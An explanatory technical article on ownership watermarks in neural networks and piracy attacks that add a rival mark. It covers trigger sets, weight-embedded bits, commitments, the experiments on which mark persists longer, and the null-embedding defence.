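# Ownership piracy: when a disputed AI model carries two watermarks

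## Ownership watermarks and three ways to attack them

An ownership watermark, or mark, is a hidden property that a developer puts into an AI model while training it, to try to prove later that the model is theirs. Nobody would come across the property by accident, and only the developer knows how to test for it. In an attack called ownership piracy, somebody else gets a copy of the model and trains in a second mark without removing the first. If the two parties go before a judge, the developer's test detects the owner's mark and the other claimant's test detects the rival mark, so the judge has two valid proofs of ownership for the same model.

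This outcome is not hard to produce. *EmbTracker* (2026) describes a way to watermark language models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. In one test, a dishonest participant used the same method to add its own mark to a marked copy. The attack lowered the verification rate of the owner's mark from 100% to 98.43%, while the new mark's rate was 99.67%. A judge who relied on those two rates to decide which mark came first would probably choose the wrong one.

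Disputes over a model's origin also happen outside the laboratory, where the evidence may be unplanned. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the Stanford project's model Llama3-V and a model from the Chinese company ModelBest could both identify certain ancient Chinese characters, and they made the same mistakes. A research team had spent months scanning and labelling those characters by hand and had never published the data. The Stanford team apologised. Huawei, by contrast, denied copying. In July 2025 its research division rejected claims that a version of its Pangu Pro language model had copied elements of an Alibaba model, and said it had developed and trained the model independently, as The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports. When a company denies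 copying, somebody has to weigh the technical evidence, and a deliberate mark would be better evidence than a resemblance.

Someone can copy a model by taking the file of its parameters, the numbers set during training, which many developers publish. Someone can also use model extraction, which means sending inputs to a model through its ordinary interface, collecting the answers and training a new model on them. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports an accusation of this kind of copying from September 2026, when OpenAI alleged that its competitor Moonshot had practised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, on a wide scale. Extraction is a problem for the owner because the copier never touches the original parameters, and the watermark may not pass into the new ones.

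### Trigger sets

Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, sorts watermarks into two families. In one, the owner trains the model to give odd answers to a secret list of inputs; in the other, the owner writes a message into the model's parameters. The founding work on both used small networks that sort images into ten or a hundred classes.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed an early scheme with a secret list in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They collected 100 abstract images that belonged to none of the classifier's classes and gave each a random class label, such as "automobile". Such a list of inputs with preassigned, usually wrong, outputs is called a trigger set. They then trained the classifier on its normal photographs, adding two trigger images to every batch. A neural network has more parameters than its task requires,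 so it can memorise a hundred exceptions. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model watermarked from the start of training classified 93.81% of ordinary test images correctly, against 93.42% for an unmarked one. The marked model gave the preassigned class for every trigger image, while the unmarked one did so 7% of the time.

To check the mark, a judge sends the trigger images to the disputed model and measures its trigger-set accuracy, the share of images for which it returns the preassigned output. The judge needs no access to the model's internals, and the test can go unnoticed by whoever runs the model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure as involving an accuser, a suspect and a judge, with the accuser's own model having to pass the same test as the suspect's. Adi and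 colleagues also require that the labels be wrong. Otherwise, a claimant could submit a hundred cat photographs labeled "cat", and any competent classifier would match them.

An altered copy will rarely score 100%, so the judge needs a threshold, and Liu and colleagues show how much the verdict depends on it. The judge could train several independent models and use the highest score that any of them reaches. This threshold is low enough to catch nearly every thief, but it also catches some innocent developers. Alternatively, the judge could produce several copies by model extraction and use the lowest of their scores, which protects innocent developers but lets a thief escape by slightly damaging the watermark. Liu and colleagues consider an average over both kinds of model the most sensible choice in practice. The judge must set the threshold before the first claim arrives, and so has to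 calculate it using their own model and trigger set.

### Marks in the weights

The other family is slightly older. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a string of bits into the parameters, or weights, of an image classifier. The owner chooses a message of $T$ bits and one layer of the network, and averages the layer's filters into a single vector of weights, $w$. The owner also draws a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers, with one row for each bit. To read bit $j$, one multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in row $j$ and adds up the products:

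$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } b_j = 0.$$

In an unmarked network these sums fall on either side of zero at random. To write the message, the owner adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda\,E_R(w).$$

Here $E_0$ is the error on the ordinary task, and $E_R$ is large when the sums lie on the wrong side of zero for their bits. The factor $\lambda$, 0.01 in the experiments, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A large network has many almost equally good solutions, so training can find one that also contains the message. Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into a layer whose averaged filters come to 576 numbers. The test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it.

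A judge needs the model's parameters to read this mark, and a suspect who offers the model only through an interface is unlikely to volunteer them. But the mark can hold information, such as the owner's digital signature, whereas a match with a list of random labels gives only a yes or no.

A newer scheme for language models combines the two advantages. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) encodes a 64-bit name for the owner in the answers to 192 ordinary factual questions, with enough redundancy that the name can be recovered even if some answers are wrong. Each question has two candidate answers, and a secret key determines which stands for 0 and which for 1. The owner edits one layer of the model so that about half of the answers switch. Anyone with the key can then recover the name by asking the questions.

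### What a match is worth

A trigger set works as evidence because an innocent model would hardly ever match it. Take 100 trigger inputs and a model with 10 classes. If the owner drew every label at random, an unmarked model has one chance in ten of matching each of them, and it will match about 10 of the 100. The chance of 80 or more matches is

$$\sum_{k=80}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{100-k} \approx 6.7\times 10^{-61},$$

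or about 7 in 10<sup>61</sup>. Adi and colleagues use the same binomial model to decide how long a trigger set must be, and the 7 matches of their unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier are close to the 10 that it predicts. For the 256-bit message of Uchida and colleagues, with a matrix that the owner drew at random beforehand, the corresponding calculation is a coin toss for each bit, and the chance that an unmarked network gets them all right is about 9 in 10<sup>78</sup>.

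The randomness in this calculation comes from drawing the labels. The model's answers may follow patterns, and it may well give the same answer to the same image every time. The figure therefore holds only if whoever fixed the labels did not know the model's answers. A claimant who has already seen the model can show it a hundred abstract images, record its answers and present them as an old secret. The model will match all 100 labels, and anyone who applied the formula blindly would rule out luck with even more confidence than before. A mark like this, which its holder found or computed without training it into the model, is a counterfeit mark.

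Hong and colleagues put the chance that an unrelated language model yields the owner's name at about 2.1 in 10<sup>33</sup>, but they note that this bound, too, assumes that the owner chose the key in advance. A claimant who picks the key after questioning a model can decide for each question which answer counts as 0, and so can read any name out of any model. Better error-correcting codes do not prevent this, because the name read out this way contains no errors.

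The usual remedy is a commitment, a published code that fixes a secret without revealing it. The owner combines the secret list with a random number, runs them through a hash function (a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters) and publishes the string. Outsiders cannot work out the list from the string, which cryptographers call hiding. The owner also cannot later find a different list that gives the same string, which they call binding. In a dispute, the owner hands over the list and the random number, and the judge recomputes the string. Adi and colleagues commit to every trigger image and label this way. They add that the codes must be public before anybody runs the check, so that a party cannot make up a key after seeing the model.

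That condition leaves a gap, because a commitment can be published before the check but after the model was trained. An attacker with a stolen copy can draw up a list with random labels, commit to it, and then train it into the copy. The attacker chose those labels without looking at the model's answers, just as the owner did, so the figure of 7 in 10<sup>61</sup> applies equally to both lists.

### Corruption, piracy and takeover

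Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, classify attacks by the attacker's goal. In corruption, the attacker removes or damages the owner's watermark so that it no longer verifies. In piracy, the attacker adds a rival watermark alongside the owner's, so both can claim ownership. In takeover, the attacker replaces the owner's watermark with a rival one, so only the attacker's claim verifies.

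| Attack | Does the owner's mark verify? | Does the rival mark verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | No | No |
| Piracy | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover | No | Yes |

Takeover is the worst of these attacks for the owner. It also misleads the judge, who will see one valid watermark and decide for the thief without noticing anything odd. Piracy, by contrast, leaves two conflicting watermarks that the judge can see.

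Li and colleagues make three assumptions about the attacker. First, the owner's marking procedure is public and the attacker follows the same one, so only the key is secret. Second, the attacker wants a model that still works, so an attack that sharply lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs counts as a failure. Third, the attacker has limited data and computing power. Somebody with as much data as the owner would do better to train a model from scratch, which would leave nothing to dispute. Under this last assumption, the defender only has to make an attack cost more than a reasonable licence, not make it impossible.

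Later experiments do not always keep to these terms. *DeepTracer* (2025) gives the attacker the training data of the victim's model. In its test on image classifiers, the attacker used 20% of the training images to embed a rival mark and the other 80% as queries for model extraction. In the extracted models, the owner's mark had success rates of 100%, 95.15% and 100% on three tasks. The rival mark reached 11.16%, 9.79% and 0.89%, roughly chance level for ten, ten and a hundred classes. Only the owner could claim the resulting model, so the attack failed, and the table has no row for this outcome. But a pirate does not have to use model extraction. In *EmbTracker*'s test, the dishonest participant kept the parameters, and both marks survived.

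Boenisch instead divides attacks into five classes, from weak to strong: detection, suppression, forging, overwriting and removal. Removal is the same as corruption. Overwriting is weak when the old and new marks coexist, which is piracy, and strong when the new mark replaces the old, which is takeover. Suppression has no exact counterpart in the scheme of Li and colleagues. The thief leaves the mark in the model but spots likely trigger inputs and changes the model's answers to them, which looks just like corruption to a judge who can only send queries. In detection, the attacker only learns that a mark exists. Forging covers counterfeit marks and the case of a stranger who recovers the owner's mark and claims it. It also covers adding a new mark that makes ownership ambiguous, which is hard to tell apart from weak overwriting.

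The terminology is still not settled. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), which deals with classifiers that represent each class by a single long vector, uses "unmodified piracy" for using a stolen model as it is, with no second watermark. It reserves "watermark overwriting" for an attack that trains a competing trigger set into the model. Hong and colleagues use "ownership piracy" for choosing a key after the fact, which does not change the model. A claim that a watermark resists piracy can therefore mean very different things, depending on the claimant's definition.

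Part of the confusion comes from mixing aims with methods. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on less data than the original training used, and it can serve all three aims. An attacker who fine-tunes only on ordinary images may erase the owner's watermark, which is corruption. If the images include rival triggers, fine-tuning adds a second watermark, and the result is piracy or takeover depending on how much of the owner's watermark survives. "Takeover by retraining" therefore names both an aim and a method, and the attacker may not achieve the aim.

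Whether an attack counts as a takeover or piracy also depends on the judge's threshold. When Li and colleagues retrained marked classifiers with rival triggers, the owner's trigger-set accuracy stayed at about 98% in some of them but fell to 48.8% in one that reads handwritten digits, where guessing would give about 10%. The attack on that model would be a takeover under an 80% threshold but piracy under a 30% threshold.

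### Why a valid mark does not settle priority

Watermark designers have mostly worried about thieves who try to remove a mark, as Liu and colleagues observe, and they have made progress against them. Hong and colleagues tested their method on three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They recovered the owner's name in every test after fine-tuning, after merging with other models, after deleting some weights and after storing the weights with less precision. But this robustness does little against a pirate, because if the method is public, the pirate can use it to add a rival mark that may be just as hard to remove as the owner's.

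Adi and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2018 and described two things an owner might want in a case of piracy. The first is that the old mark persists, which is enough to prevent a takeover. The second, which they call stronger, is that people can either tell the new mark from the old one or easily remove the new one without knowing what it is. They concede that a removable mark is generally inconsistent with their own requirement that nobody be able to remove a mark.

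A signature does not prevent piracy either. Boenisch explains that linking a watermark to its owner's identity keeps others from claiming that watermark. However, a pirate can sign a rival watermark instead of claiming the owner's.

Once commitments have dealt with lists written after the fact, a valid mark is good evidence that its holder trained the disputed model, or a model it descends from, at some time. Both the maker and the pirate have done this, and a mark doesn't show when, so a judge needs another difference between the claimants to decide who came first. Adi and colleagues looked for one in the marks themselves, hoping that a later mark would wear off sooner under fine-tuning. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) instead relies on what each party can produce, since the maker should still have the unmarked model and the pirate started with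 a marked copy. For two marks that verify almost equally well, *EmbTracker* falls back on the dates when the parties registered them with a trusted authority.

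## A second set of trigger images in one classifier

Adi and colleagues had a reason to expect that a later mark would wear off sooner. They had marked their classifiers in two ways. Some networks learned the abstract trigger images from the start of training. Others were first trained without a mark, then trained further with the trigger images mixed in. Both kinds gave the preassigned class for every trigger image, so a judge who only counts matches cannot tell them apart. They also did about equally well on ordinary test images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, with 73.67% and 73.62% correct.

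The two kinds of mark differed in how well they survived fine-tuning. The team tried four procedures, none of which used trigger images. Two changed only the output layer, the last step of the network, which turns its internal measurements of an image into a class. The other two changed every layer, and the harsher one first filled the output layer with random numbers, so the network had to relearn its classes. Marks from the start of training kept roughly the same trigger-set accuracy under every procedure. Marks added to a finished network never did better and sometimes did much worse, especially under the harshest procedure on CIFAR-100.

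### The piracy test of 2018

A pirate can only mark a finished network, so Adi and colleagues expected a rival mark to be as fragile as the marks they had themselves added after training. They started from a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, that had been trained on the owner's trigger set from the beginning. Training had lasted 60 epochs, or passes through the training images. Each batch included two trigger images, so the network had been trained on each trigger image about 600 times.

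The team then collected 100 different images for the attacker and trained the marked network on them for the same number of epochs. Finally, they fine-tuned all the layers, keeping the output layer in one version and replacing its weights with random numbers in the other.

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the owner's mark survived the fine-tuning, while the rival mark weakened sharply. The team published this result as a bar chart without numerical values. The owner's trigger-set accuracy rose during the fine-tuning, which implies that adding the rival set had lowered it slightly.

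They tentatively suggested that a network that learns its trigger images and its ordinary photographs together may store the two in a similar way, so that further training on photographs also supports the triggers. A later set is added to a network that already works without it, so further training can drop that set without making the network worse at classifying photographs. People sometimes say that the earlier mark sits deeper, which is a metaphor, since nobody located the two marks in different layers.

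The result suggests a test of which watermark came first. The judge measures the disputed model's accuracy on each trigger set, fine-tunes a copy of the model on ordinary images, measures again, and takes the mark that lasts longer to be the older one. The usual check needs only queries, but this test requires the model's parameters, or at least a service that will fine-tune the model on request.

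Even if the test works, it helps only owners who marked their model during its original training, and Adi and colleagues say that the question of piracy is meaningful only in that case. A developer who marks a finished model adds the watermark the same way a pirate does, and there is no evidence from the experiment that the older of two watermarks added after training would outlast the newer.

### A repetition with the opposite result

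Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on four tasks. They trained the rival mark for as many epochs as the owner's mark, then fine-tuned for another ten. The rival mark was more robust on all four tasks. On three of them (handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10), it kept an average trigger-set accuracy of 82% (±3 points), while the owner's mark fell to 57% (±2 points).

A judge who relied on persistence would have named the pirate as the maker. With the 80% threshold that Li and colleagues use for their own watermark, the verdict would have looked even clearer, because the judge's fine-tuning would typically have turned piracy into takeover, leaving only the rival mark able to verify.

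The team also ran a wider experiment, without the final fine-tuning, to see whether a pirate could add a second mark to a model under either of two marking schemes. They gave the attacker 5,000 of the original training images and ten epochs of training, or one epoch for a network that recognises the faces of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. For the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the owner's triggers were the original abstract images and the pirate's were 100 pieces of abstract art from an image search. The other scheme, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, stamps a fixed pattern on ordinary photographs and trains the network to put every stamped photograph in one class. The owner's stamp was the word "TEXT" in black at the bottom of the image, and the pirate's was "HELLO" in white at the top.

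| Scheme | Task | Ordinary accuracy, before → after (%) | Owner's mark, before → after (%) | Rival mark, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.5 → 97.4 | 100.0 → 48.8 | 93.0 |
| Abstract images | YouTube Faces | 98.4 → 95.4 | 99.8 → 53.3 | 98.0 |
| Abstract images | German traffic signs | 96.0 → 95.7 | 100.0 → 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Abstract images | CIFAR-10 | 84.7 → 84.0 | 100.0 → 98.2 | 98.0 |
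| Stamped word | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.6 → 98.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stamped word | YouTube Faces | 98.4 → 98.1 | 100.0 → 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Stamped word | German traffic signs | 96.1 → 96.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stamped word | CIFAR-10 | 86.0 → 85.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 |

The attack embedded the rival mark in all eight cases, and ordinary accuracy never fell by more than three points. In five cases, the attack barely affected the owner's mark, and the two marks verified equally well. With abstract images on the digit and face tasks, the owner's mark verified only about half as well after the attack. Those two networks also lost the most ordinary accuracy, so the attack probably changed them more than the others. The 83.2% for stamped faces is an average with a standard deviation of 34.4 points, so some runs must have lost most of the owner's mark while others kept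 it.

A watermark is still strong evidence against luck when its match rate is halved. By the binomial calculation, a digit classifier without the watermark would match 49 or more of 100 trigger images about 5 times in 10<sup>23</sup>. A judge who checks only whether each party's watermark could be an accident will therefore accept both. Comparing the watermarks' strength instead would favor the pirate in these two cases, before any fine-tuning.

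### What could explain the disagreement

The repetition copied the sequence of steps, but other things differed between the two laboratories, and each of them could matter.

The best tested candidate is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) suspected that marks had survived fine-tuning in earlier studies because the steps were too small to change the network enough. They marked classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using Adi and colleagues' method, then fine-tuned all layers, starting at a rate of 0.00001 and doubling it every 20 epochs. The mark had hardly changed after about 140 epochs, when the rate reached around 0.001, the rate used in the 2018 fine-tuning. It began to fade noticeably at around 0.005 and faded substantially only at higher rates. The results were similar whether the fine-tuning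 used a fifth of the training images or all of them.

This explains why one mark can survive gentle fine-tuning, but not why the newer of two marks should be stronger, since Chen and colleagues never added a rival. A high learning rate also doesn't account for everything Li and colleagues saw. They trained their digit reader at a constant rate of 0.001, and if they also fine-tuned it at that rate, the rival mark won there at the same nominal rate as in 2018.

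The choice of images may matter more. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2018 fine-tuning used the same ordinary images as the owner's training. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) instead held back 30% of the CIFAR-10 images available for ordinary training and fine-tuned the finished networks on those. They tested five marking schemes, including the one from 2018, and trigger-set accuracy fell under all five, at learning rates no higher than 0.001 and in networks including a ResNet-18.

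Then they trained the weakened networks for 30 epochs on the owner's original images, without any triggers, and in many cases the mark came back. Some noise-pattern marks that mild fine-tuning had weakened returned to 100%. Recovery was clearest for trigger images unrelated to the network's task, the kind Adi and colleagues use. Ngo and colleagues explain that the original training settles on parameters that suit both the photographs and the triggers. Mild fine-tuning moves the network only a short way from those parameters, and more training on the same photographs moves it back towards them.

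If that account is right, the 2018 test favoured the owner from the start. Fine-tuning on the owner's photographs would have pulled the network towards the parameters at which the owner's mark works, which fits the observation that the mark rose. Fine-tuning on the pirate's images might likewise revive the pirate's mark, in which case whoever supplied the images would win. This is conjecture, because Ngo and colleagues studied networks with only one mark each.

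Other results suggest that the images matter, and that the type of mark does too. The owner's mark in the 2018 CIFAR-10 classifier survived retraining of all layers on CIFAR-10, but it fell to 72% when Adi and colleagues retrained the network on STL-10, another collection of photographs, and to 62% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) reports a fine-tuning attack that used 1,000 altered test images in place of the training set. The attack cut trigger-set accuracy by about 74% for an earlier scheme based on secret key images, but by only about 1% for one that stamps a logo on the image.

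Architecture is a weaker explanation. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has six convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and three ordinary ones. Before the attack it classified 84.7% of test images correctly, about nine points fewer than the ResNet-18. A small network may have less spare capacity, so a second list of exceptions might crowd out the first. Nobody has tested this with two marks, and even one mark does not reliably survive in larger networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), ten epochs of fine-tuning left accuracy on a mark made of abstract images at 60% in a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. On the study's other four datasets the figure ranged from 26% to 100%, though on CIFAR-100, where it was lowest, fine-tuning also reduced ordinary accuracy by more than five points.

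Li and colleagues also allowed longer training, with up to 120 epochs for the traffic signs, 300 for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, compared with 60 in the original experiment. During this training, the pirate repeatedly trains the network on the rival triggers and never on the owner's. In the wider experiment, ten epochs of this left the owner's mark at about 98% on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. In the repetition, after a much longer attack and ten epochs of fine-tuning, the average over three tasks was 57%. The long attack probably caused much of the drop, but the fine-tuning may have contributed, and the published averages don't separate the two.

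None of these studies put two marks in a network and then changed one condition at a time, so the conflict between the two piracy experiments is unresolved. Researchers have directly tested only one of the four explanations, the learning rate, and they did so with a single mark.

### Whether a model records the order of its training

Fine-tuning is an indirect way to find out what a network learned first. Later studies of language models looked for traces of the training order itself and found that the most recent material leaves the strongest trace.

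Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, base their test on the observation that language models memorise text better the later it appears in training. A developer who has kept the order of the training texts can measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each one. If the model descends from the developer's, texts from later in training tend to get slightly higher probabilities. The effect is too small to detect in a single text but unmistakable over many. The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly published language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the correlation between training order and probability was so strong that it would arise by chance at most about once in a hundred million times.

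This is evidence against the idea that earlier marks are embedded more deeply, and it agrees with what Li and colleagues found. But the settings are very different, and a classifier trained on a trigger image 600 times may retain it differently from a language model trained on a passage once.

The method was designed to show that one model descends from another, not to compare two marks. In a piracy case, each party could show a trace of its own training, but the maker could account for all of the original training, while the pirate could account only for the later training. This is a better sign of who came first than the strength of either trace. The maker would have to keep the training order secret, since anybody can present a published list, and commit to it in advance, as with a trigger set.

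In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on six sets of questions and answers about people under invented names, one set after another. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question. A simple classifier that used only these numbers could distinguish names in the first set from names in the sixth with more than 90% accuracy, including names it had not seen before. Guessing would give 50%. After they trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy was still about 63%.

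So a model can carry a readable record of the order in which it learned things, at least for similar material learned in separate stages. But repeated or longer training can change that record, which weakens it as evidence of who came first. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the older sets, it moved to the position of the most recent set. Training on a set for 15 epochs instead of 5 also made it look more recent. They expect a large enough difference in training to reverse the apparent order of two sets.

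An owner usually trains a mark thoroughly, so a pirate who trained a rival mark only lightly might make it look like the older one. To build the classifier, the judge would also need examples from known stages of the model's training, and the parties to a dispute disagree about those stages. The experiment did not include watermarks, so whether its method would work on trigger sets is still a guess.

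### How much a lasting mark can prove

How well a mark persists depends on how it was made as well as when. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* compares eleven schemes under the same fine-tuning. One scheme uses trigger images unrelated to the network's task and assigns them all to a single class. It kept at least 92.8% on all five collections of images. The scheme of Adi and colleagues, which assigns a random class to each abstract image, kept as little as 26%. The study attributes the difference partly to the shared class, which gives the network one rule to learn instead of many exceptions. Ngo and colleagues also found that a shared class usually lasts longer. A pirate's mark could therefore outlast the owner's if its design is sturdier, whichever was added first. Even if the judge made both parties use the same scheme, the pirate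 could run the judge's test in private and make a claim only with a mark that had passed.

The owner's mark may also be gone before the judge sees the model, leaving the judge unable to compare how well the two marks persist. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, dispute the claim that nobody can remove such a mark without knowing the trigger set. They report removing it completely with public data alone, using about as much computation as training a network.

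Ngo and colleagues saw trigger-set accuracy swing between low and high values from one epoch to the next, particularly at the larger learning rates. If accuracy swings like this for both watermarks, the verdict could depend on the epoch at which the judge happens to stop.

A careful judge could try to calibrate the test by training several networks of the disputed kind, adding the two parties' marks in both orders, and checking whether the older mark reliably lasts longer under one fixed procedure. This is affordable for small classifiers. For a large language model, it would mean repeating the most expensive part of the owner's work several times, and the answer would hold only for the marks and images the judge had tried.

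Without such a calibration, the fact that one mark outlasts the other should count for very little in an ownership dispute. The two direct experiments gave opposite results, and the later work offers at least as much reason to expect the newer mark to last longer. Li and colleagues concluded that the problem arises because networks can be trained further, and they set out to design a mark that nobody could add later.

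## A watermark tied to the model's accuracy

Li and colleagues called their solution null embedding. It drastically changes part of the input and trains the model to give the same answer it would give without the change. Adding such a mark to a finished network would damage the network so badly that it would no longer be worth claiming.

If the technique works as intended, a judge never has to work out which of two marks is older, because a working model can carry only one mark of this kind and its holder must have been involved with the model from the start.

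### Two conditions on one pattern

The owner starts with a pattern, a small square of black and white cells. For the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, the square measures 6 by 6 and covers 36 of the 1,024 pixels. Stamping the pattern on a photograph replaces the pixels underneath. A white cell sets its pixel to +2,000 and a black cell sets it to −2,000, while ordinary colour values run from 0 to 255. With $p$ for the pattern and $\lambda = 2000$, the stamped version of an image $x$ is

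$$(x \oplus p)_i = \begin{cases} +\lambda & \text{if cell } i \text{ is white} \\ -\lambda & \text{if cell } i \text{ is black} \\ x_i & \text{if pixel } i \text{ lies outside the square.} \end{cases}$$

The null condition is that the stamp makes no difference. For every image $x$ of class $y$, the model $F$ must satisfy

$$F(x \oplus p) = F(x) = y.$$

The network must still label a picture of a horse as a horse when the stamp is in one corner. This is a strange requirement, because the stamped pixels are nearly eight times as bright as white, or just as far below black.

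The other condition concerns the inverted pattern $\bar p$, in which black and white change places. Every image stamped with $\bar p$ must get the same fixed label $y_W$, whatever it shows:

$$F(x \oplus \bar p) = y_W.$$

Li and colleagues call this part true embedding, and the two conditions together make a dual embedding. In *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Altınay (2024) explains that true embedding is meant to confirm the mark when the null test alone might give a false positive.

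The null condition alone could produce a false positive, because a network that ignores those 36 pixels would meet it for every pattern in that position, including a rival's. Such a network cannot also give $y_W$ for the inverted pattern. To satisfy both conditions, a network has to use the pixels and respond to one pattern but not to its inverse.

The training procedure combines the two conditions with the ordinary task. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the following sum small over the training images:

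$$L(\theta) = \ell\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(F_\theta(x \oplus p),\,y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(F_\theta(x \oplus \bar p),\,y_W\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. The first term is the usual penalty for misclassifying a plain photograph, and on its own would produce an ordinary classifier. The $\alpha$ term penalises misclassifying a photograph stamped with the pattern, and the $\beta$ term penalises giving a photograph with the inverted stamp any label other than $y_W$. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the two halves of the mark count relative to the ordinary task. All three terms apply from the first epoch, so the network trains on the pattern while it is learning to classify photographs, not afterwards.

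Unlike a trigger set, a null embedding applies to every image, so a judge can make new test inputs by stamping more images. The null test also counts correct classifications, so a model must perform its ordinary task accurately to pass.

### From a signature to a pattern

If claimants could design their own patterns, a pirate would look for one that the stolen network already tolerates, or one very close to the owner's. Li and colleagues prevent this by computing the pattern from a digital signature. The owner writes a short string $v$ that identifies them and includes a timestamp, though the signer supplies the time. They sign it with a private key $sk$, and a hash function $H$ turns the signature $\sigma$ into the cells of an $n$-by-$n$ square:

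$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, v), \qquad \text{cells} = H(\sigma) \bmod 2^{n^2}.$$

The remainder is a number with $n^2$ binary digits, one for each cell. Further hashes give the position of the square in an image of height $h$ and width $w$:

$$\text{row} = H_1(\sigma) \bmod (h-n), \qquad \text{column} = H_2(\sigma) \bmod (w-n).$$

The fixed label comes from the signature in the same way. To check a claim, the judge verifies the signature with the claimant's public key, recomputes the pattern, stamps it on some images and queries the model with them.

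The separate hash functions matter because using one hash for both coordinates, as Altınay's pseudocode does, would always give two equal remainders on a square image. The pattern could then lie only along the diagonal, in 26 places instead of 676.

A 6-by-6 square has $2^{36}$ possible arrangements of cells, about 69 billion, and can go in 676 positions, which gives about 46 trillion possible stamps. Changing one character of the string changes the signature and scrambles the pattern completely. A pirate who wanted one particular stamp would have to sign about 46 trillion strings, on average, to get it.

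The hash is a good defence against a pirate designing a pattern, but a weaker one against a pirate selecting one. A pirate can sign many strings in private and show the judge only the most favourable result. If one pattern in a million happened to suit the stolen network, the pirate could expect to find one after about a million signatures. The scheme therefore still needs such patterns to be very rare, because their rarity determines how many signatures the pirate must try.

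### What happened to the pirates

Li and colleagues tested piracy on six classification tasks. They trained ten watermarked models for each task and attacked each model with 50 rival patterns, for 3,000 attempts in all. The attacker followed the owner's procedure with a different signature and had 5,000 of the original training images, or 2,000 for two of the tasks.

Before the attack, the models classified 87% to 99% of ordinary test images correctly, depending on the task. Afterwards, they classified 11% to 36% correctly. The rival watermark reached only 5% to 28%, far below the 80% threshold, whereas the same team's attacks on the two earlier schemes had succeeded every time.

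The two failures are connected. A model that gets only a third of plain photographs right will hardly do better on stamped ones, so it cannot pass the null test for anybody. The owner's watermark is presumably lost too. Judged by outcome, this would be corruption, but the attacker has also ruined the model they wanted to own.

The rival mark still failed when the team extended the attack to 100 epochs. With a very low learning rate, the network kept its ordinary accuracy but did not learn the rival mark.

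According to the paper's abstract, the owner's mark also survived fine-tuning, model compression, transfer learning (adapting a finished network to a new task) and existing methods for finding and removing hidden triggers. A company that licenses its models would have little use for a mark that blocked rivals but was lost under ordinary use.

The watermark can lower the model's ordinary accuracy and makes training more expensive. Altınay puts the accuracy loss in the original experiments at up to 1.5%, which a developer who has spent months gaining one point on a medical classifier may not want to accept. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the training cost rose about tenfold. The owner of a digit reader would barely notice because the model is so cheap to train. The same increase would rule the method out for a very large model, although one result on handwritten digits is a poor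 guide to how much the cost would rise for such a model.

### Why a late pattern does so much damage

Altınay measured how trained networks respond to an unfamiliar stamp. Unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers had an average loss of 0.85 on ordinary test photographs and 73.6 on stamped ones. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. A loss of 73.6 on a single image means that the network gave the correct class a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>32</sup>. The stamp therefore not only hides part of the picture but also makes the network extremely confident in a wrong answer.

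Training then adjusts the weights to correct this. In the first layer, the correction to each weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, so a pixel at 2,000 can change a weight nearly eight times as much as a white pixel can. At a normal learning rate, these corrections could easily erase what the layer had learned about photographs. At a very low rate, the layer keeps what it learned but changes too little to accommodate the pattern. A network trained on the pattern from the start has not yet learned anything the corrections could erase, so it can learn about photographs while accommodating the pattern.

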